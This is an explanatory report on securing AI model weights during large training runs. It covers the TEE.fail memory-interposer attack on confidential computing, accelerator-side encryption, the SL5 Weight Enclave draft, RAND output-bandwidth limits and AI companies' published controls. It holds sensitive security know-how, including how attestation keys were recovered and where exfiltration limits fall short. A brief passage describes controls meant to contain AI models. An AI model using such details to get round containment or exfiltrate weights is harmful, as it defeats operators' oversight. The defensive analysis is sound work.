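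The difference between basic and sophisticated physical attacks has turned out to be small. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used an interposer, built for less than $1,000, on a server's DDR5 memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the memory for long enough can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover secret keys, including one that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

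A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine, because an attacker could use it to sign a report for an unprotected server, and the key service would then release the checkpoint keys to that server. The researchers showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's report. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside their threat models.

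A state intelligence service could plausibly place someone in a data centre or tamper with servers on their way there, so the operator has to plan for these attacks. It can limit the damage by listing its own processors and accelerators and having the key service reject reports from any others. An attacker then couldn't buy a similar server, extract its key and use it remotely, but would need physical access to a listed machine. Guards, locked racks and tamper detection can make that much harder. Accelerator memory is also harder to tap than host memory because it is inside the package.

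### Leaving the host processor out

If the host never has the weights in plaintext, an interposer on its memory can't reveal them. Huawei researchers designed *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) on this principle for the company's Ascend accelerators. The system requires no confidential virtual machine and no trust in the host.

The owner encrypts the model and data before sending them to the host, which copies the ciphertext to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts the contents and starts work only after the host gives up its access to that part of the accelerator's memory. The accelerator also checks the programs the host has asked it to run, because a malicious one could copy the weights out. When the task ends, the accelerator protects the results before the host regains access to the memory.

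Tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed little slowdown. The tests didn't involve a large training cluster, where accelerators on different nodes would have to authenticate one another and exchange encrypted gradients without help from their hosts. Graphcore's prototype didn't solve this problem either.

This approach would stop the guest operating system, the host driver and PyTorch's host processes from reading the weights, which excludes much more software than NVIDIA's design does. But today's training software relies on the host to handle plaintext tensors when saving, resharding and loading checkpoints. Those functions would have to move to the accelerator or work on ciphertext, and the accelerator's firmware would grow to support them. NVIDIA's method leaves more software inside the trusted boundary but can run existing training programs with few changes, which makes it more realistic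 for a run that starts soon.

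## How many components must still be trusted?

On an ordinary cluster, almost every component around the weights could expose them, but very few need to read them. The table lists thirteen components, from the training program to the disk, on a cluster doing one pretraining run. The third column gives the minimum each component would need to work with if the accelerators did their own encryption.

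| Component | Privilege | Least it needs | Can the operator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program and framework | Ordinary user, with control of the accelerators | Plaintext, on the accelerator | No |
| Checkpoint library | Same as the training program | Ciphertext and tensor positions | No, but it can be simpler |
| Accelerator driver | Kernel | Ciphertext | No |
| Accelerator firmware | Full control of the chip | Plaintext | No |
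| Host kernel | Full control of the node | Ciphertext | No, but hardware can shut it out |
| Network cards and switches | Cards can access memory directly | Ciphertext | No |
| Scheduler daemon | Root | Neither | No, but it can run outside the protected part |
| Container runtime | Root | Neither | Yes, if Slurm starts the program directly |
| Filesystem client | Kernel, or the application's process | Ciphertext | Yes, if the run uses an object store |
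| Storage servers | None on training nodes | Ciphertext | No |
| Key service | None on training nodes | Keys only | Only if nothing is encrypted |
| Management controller (BMC) | Below the operating system | Neither | Rarely, but operators can isolate its network |
| Monitoring agents | Often root | Neither | Mostly |

Only the training program and the accelerator firmware need the weights in plaintext. The scheduler daemon, container runtime, management controller and monitoring agents do not need the weights in any form, yet they usually run as root or with even higher privileges. An operator should remove these four components' access to the weights first, because the training program does not depend on that access.

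The build system isn't in the table because it doesn't run on the cluster. But it produces most of this software, so someone who controlled it could add code to almost any component listed.

### Why lines of code are a weak guide

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a US government security programme, says that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines. Its source is an article about Google's company-wide code repository, so the figure presumably covers far more than training software. Even a single component's line count can be misleading. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but much of that code supports hardware that a given server doesn't have.

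Flaws in small programs can also do great damage. MUNGE and runc are tiny next to the kernel, but flaws in MUNGE could have given an attacker the key to a whole Slurm cluster, and flaws in runc could have given one a way out of a container. RAND cites a backdoor, discovered in 2024 in the compression library xz, that could compromise the SSH servers administrators use for remote login, and a December 2022 attack on software that PyTorch depended on. Careful review doesn't remove every flaw either. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws in the nine years after its developers began rating them.

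A component's privileges and the range of people and programs that can send it data are better guides to its risk than the length of its code. Dependencies matter too. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they rely on so much other software, and that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort.

### Three designs

In the first design, which is ordinary practice, the training process writes plaintext checkpoints, and the operator relies on file permissions and encrypted drives to protect them. In the second, the training process encrypts each checkpoint before writing it, and a separate service holds the master key. In the third, weights leave the accelerator only as ciphertext.

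| Design | Components that could obtain plaintext | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | 12 | All except the key service |
| Encryption in the training process | 11 | The same, without the storage servers |
| Encryption inside the accelerator | 2 | Training code on the accelerator, and its firmware |

The operator also has to trust the key service in both encrypted designs, because someone who controlled it and had the ciphertext could decrypt the checkpoints.

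Encrypting in the training process cuts the number of trusted components from 12 to 11. It removes only the storage servers, but in Meta's case those are 7,500 machines. In the Llama 3 example, it would turn 80 of the 219 copies into ciphertext, and those 80 were among the easiest to steal.

The drop to two components is a smaller gain than it looks, because the accelerator's firmware would have to grow and nobody has shown this design working on a large training cluster. A confidential virtual machine is a compromise that already works on one server, but it leaves at least six components with access to plaintext: the training program, checkpoint library, driver, guest kernel, accelerator firmware and processor firmware.

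### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft of March 2026 is the closest to a published specification for the third design. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. Within it, smaller areas called Weight Enclaves contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including systems for training, inference and research into a model's internal workings.

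Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is banned. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself take place elsewhere on the isolated network.

The accelerators have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. Each accelerator keeps its keys in a secure element that the host can't read, and controls which parts of its memory the host can access. As in Huawei's Ascend-CC design, the host has no access while the data is in plaintext. The accelerators also encrypt the links between them and verify one another's identity without relying on their hosts.

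Even if all the code is signed, an attacker could combine approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation might copy part of a weight matrix into a results buffer, and another might send that buffer to the host. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could fuse many operations into larger programs and check that these can't leak weights, alone or together. The second option doesn't require the chip supplier's help, but it could make the software harder to build. It isn't yet known whether either would work for training.

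Current accelerators don't meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code checking depend on the protected virtual machine on the host processor. Operators have to ask for new features before a chip's design is final, which can be years before delivery. They should then test a sample of the finished chips, for example to confirm that the host can't read protected memory.

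The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the models it most wants to protect. The group's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 is in place.

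### How much data may leave?

The enclave's last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. Even an attacker who controlled every program inside couldn't send the weights out faster than this. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set the limit, which would depend on the size of the model.

For level 4, RAND suggests that the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For level 5, it allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave a fully isolated network. The table applies both limits to a model with 405 billion weights, for which 5% of the 16-bit weights is 40.5 GB.

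| What an attacker sends out | Size | At 50 GB a month | At 40.5 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 16-bit weights | 81 GB | 7 weeks | 2 years |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 203 GB | 4 months | 5 years |
| All the 16-bit weights | 810 GB | 16 months | 20 years |
| One full checkpoint | 4.86 TB | 8 years | 120 years |

RAND recommends planning for the first row. Models still work reasonably well with 4-bit weights, and part of a mixture-of-experts model may be dangerous without the rest, so RAND would assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data in memory. By that standard, a limit of 50 GB a month is much too high for a model of this size. The two limits are equal only for weights of about 12 TB. Since RAND's level 5 includes all the level 4 measures, the stricter limit should apply to network traffic, but an operator who read only the level 5 figure could easily miss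 this.

A limit of 40.5 GB a year is 111 MB a day, or about 10 kilobits per second. That could be enough for a pretraining run, which mainly needs to send out loss values and logs. For models that produce a lot of output, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning text from answers before sending them out, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model run it.

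Reinforcement learning would be much harder to fit within the limit. If a job like Yao and He's made 672 attempts in each 22-minute step, 111 MB a day would allow about 2.5 KB of commands for each attempt, or roughly 400 words. A coding task can easily need more. Moving the sandboxes into the enclave would save bandwidth but would also put unreviewed code written by a model next to the weights, which the enclave's software rules are meant to prevent.

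### Where do the checkpoints go?

A run that saves 4.86 TB every 13 minutes can't send its checkpoints over a link that would take decades to transfer one. The limit applies to encrypted data too, so the storage servers have to be inside the enclave even if they hold only ciphertext. Evaluation servers and the inference engines that receive new weights after each update also have to be inside. An automatic copy to Amazon's S3, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, would be impossible.

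The run still needs a copy at another site in case of fire. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. A courier could carry the copies, since one of the drives in DeepSeek's storage system could hold three Llama 3 checkpoints. Daily deliveries could limit the loss from a fire to about a day or two of training.

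RAND would be stricter. Media carrying ordinary data out of the isolated network could hold at most a hundredth of the size of the weights, or 8.1 GB here. The weights themselves could leave only inside a device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device could run or fine-tune the model but never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. The draft's rule is more practical, but it allows a complete checkpoint to leave on a pocket-sized drive, so its security depends heavily on the encryption and the people who handle the keys.

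Training one model across several sites may not be possible under these rules. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning that exchanges gradients once a day on physical media, but they call this speculative. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state. If they could, couriers would not be needed to carry the media.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

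RAND treats centralizing the weights as a condition for many other protections, since nobody can guard a copy they don't know about. From level 3, it recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

The suggested limits would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights and no more than 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. About 100 more could run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

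Software that handles the weights should be small, use as little outside code as possible and offer only simple operations. Even simple operations can be unsafe. If a function returns one chosen weight, an attacker could call it billions of times to copy the model. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one interface that runs text through the model and another that carries gradients back, so researchers can work without reading the weights.

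### What AI companies have published

OpenAI has published the most detail of the three companies considered here. Its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes training clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Several people must approve access to storage that contains weights, and the permission expires. A key management service holds credentials, and riskier tasks run in gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. The company allows exceptions when research requires them, provided other controls compensate.

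OpenAI's clusters can connect only to approved internet addresses. This restriction doesn't limit the volume of data, so an attacker who could misuse an approved address might send any amount to it. OpenAI withholds the details of its detection systems, so outsiders can't fill in the inventory table for its clusters.

In August 2026, OpenAI described much stricter rules, after an incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a new model might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. Network controls are now meant to stop one compromised program from reaching the internet or other internal networks by itself. These measures are mainly meant to contain AI models, but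 a spy who had broken into one program would face the same barriers.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold the weights of its Claude models, and called the limits preliminary. These limits are closer to the SL5 approach than OpenAI's list of approved addresses is. Anthropic also said that access to the weights required authorization from two people.

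Google DeepMind's published plan was less ambitious in 2025. Nevo pointed out that it called for only RAND's security level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. That level isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states. Nevo blames such gaps on incentives, since a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

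### What would the restrictions cost?

The most obvious drawback is slower research. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, would break its rules because they need full access to the weights. OpenAI says its new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of its workloads were still paused when it published the post.

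Much of this work can move elsewhere. Researchers can debug on small models that aren't worth stealing, and RAND would let a limited group run any code they like on the real weights in an isolated room. Pretraining also depends less on quick changes than other research does. Llama 3's run had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days, and for most changes the old code could keep running while people reviewed the new code. RAND's level 4 requires at least 24 hours for people to examine changes to the code that handles the weights. That wait is a problem when the job has crashed and can't restart without a fix, so operators would need an older approved version to fall back on.

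Outages would also last longer. RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of availability, so engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a day's outage on 16,384 accelerators would cost nearly $800,000. A company could afford a few such days to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions, but probably not one every week. RAND also advises against having a backup way to recover a lost key. That seems too strict for checkpoint keys, because splitting a key among five people would protect it against both loss and theft by one person.

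Closed firmware is a harder problem, because moving encryption into the accelerator requires the operator to put more trust in code that outsiders can't fully inspect. RAND wants source-code audits for all hardware from level 4 up, and calls accelerators and network cards a particularly large gap. However, accelerator firmware can already read the weights in all three designs, so shutting out the host removes other risks without adding a new supplier to trust, as long as the extra firmware is small and well tested.

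### Smaller code or stronger isolation?

A state that knows dozens of undisclosed software flaws might break whatever software remains, so effort could be better spent on a boundary that holds when the software fails. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of breaking each component and needs to break only one. Suppose also that a separate boundary, such as a cap on outbound data, is as hard to defeat as one component.

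| Design | Success if each chance is 10% | Success if each chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 components | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 components | 19% | 75% |
| 12 components and a boundary | 7% | 50% |
| 2 components and a boundary | 2% | 38% |

In both columns, adding one boundary helps more than removing ten components. This is also why RAND recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. An attacker with an even chance against each of eight layers would get through all of them once in 256 attempts on average.

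Real defences are never this independent. A single stolen administrator account might defeat several layers. Some of RAND's experts also thought output limits were ineffective. An output limit can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or sabotaging the run from inside, and it wouldn't protect the ideas behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while research insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

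Isolation and smaller code also support each other. An enclave that runs only signed software is practical only if people can review that software, and removing a monitoring agent is far easier than proving it safe. Rewriting PyTorch or the kernel is harder. Nevo wants the US government to fund tools for this work, including automatic rewriting and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Nevo would also test a secure facility on inference before attempting one for training, which makes sense because inference needs far fewer machines.

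AI may make the rewriting easier. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon and is already building automated attacks to test its own boundaries. But attackers will have similar tools, and Nevo warns that attackers can adopt them faster because defenders must evaluate and approve each change to a critical system.
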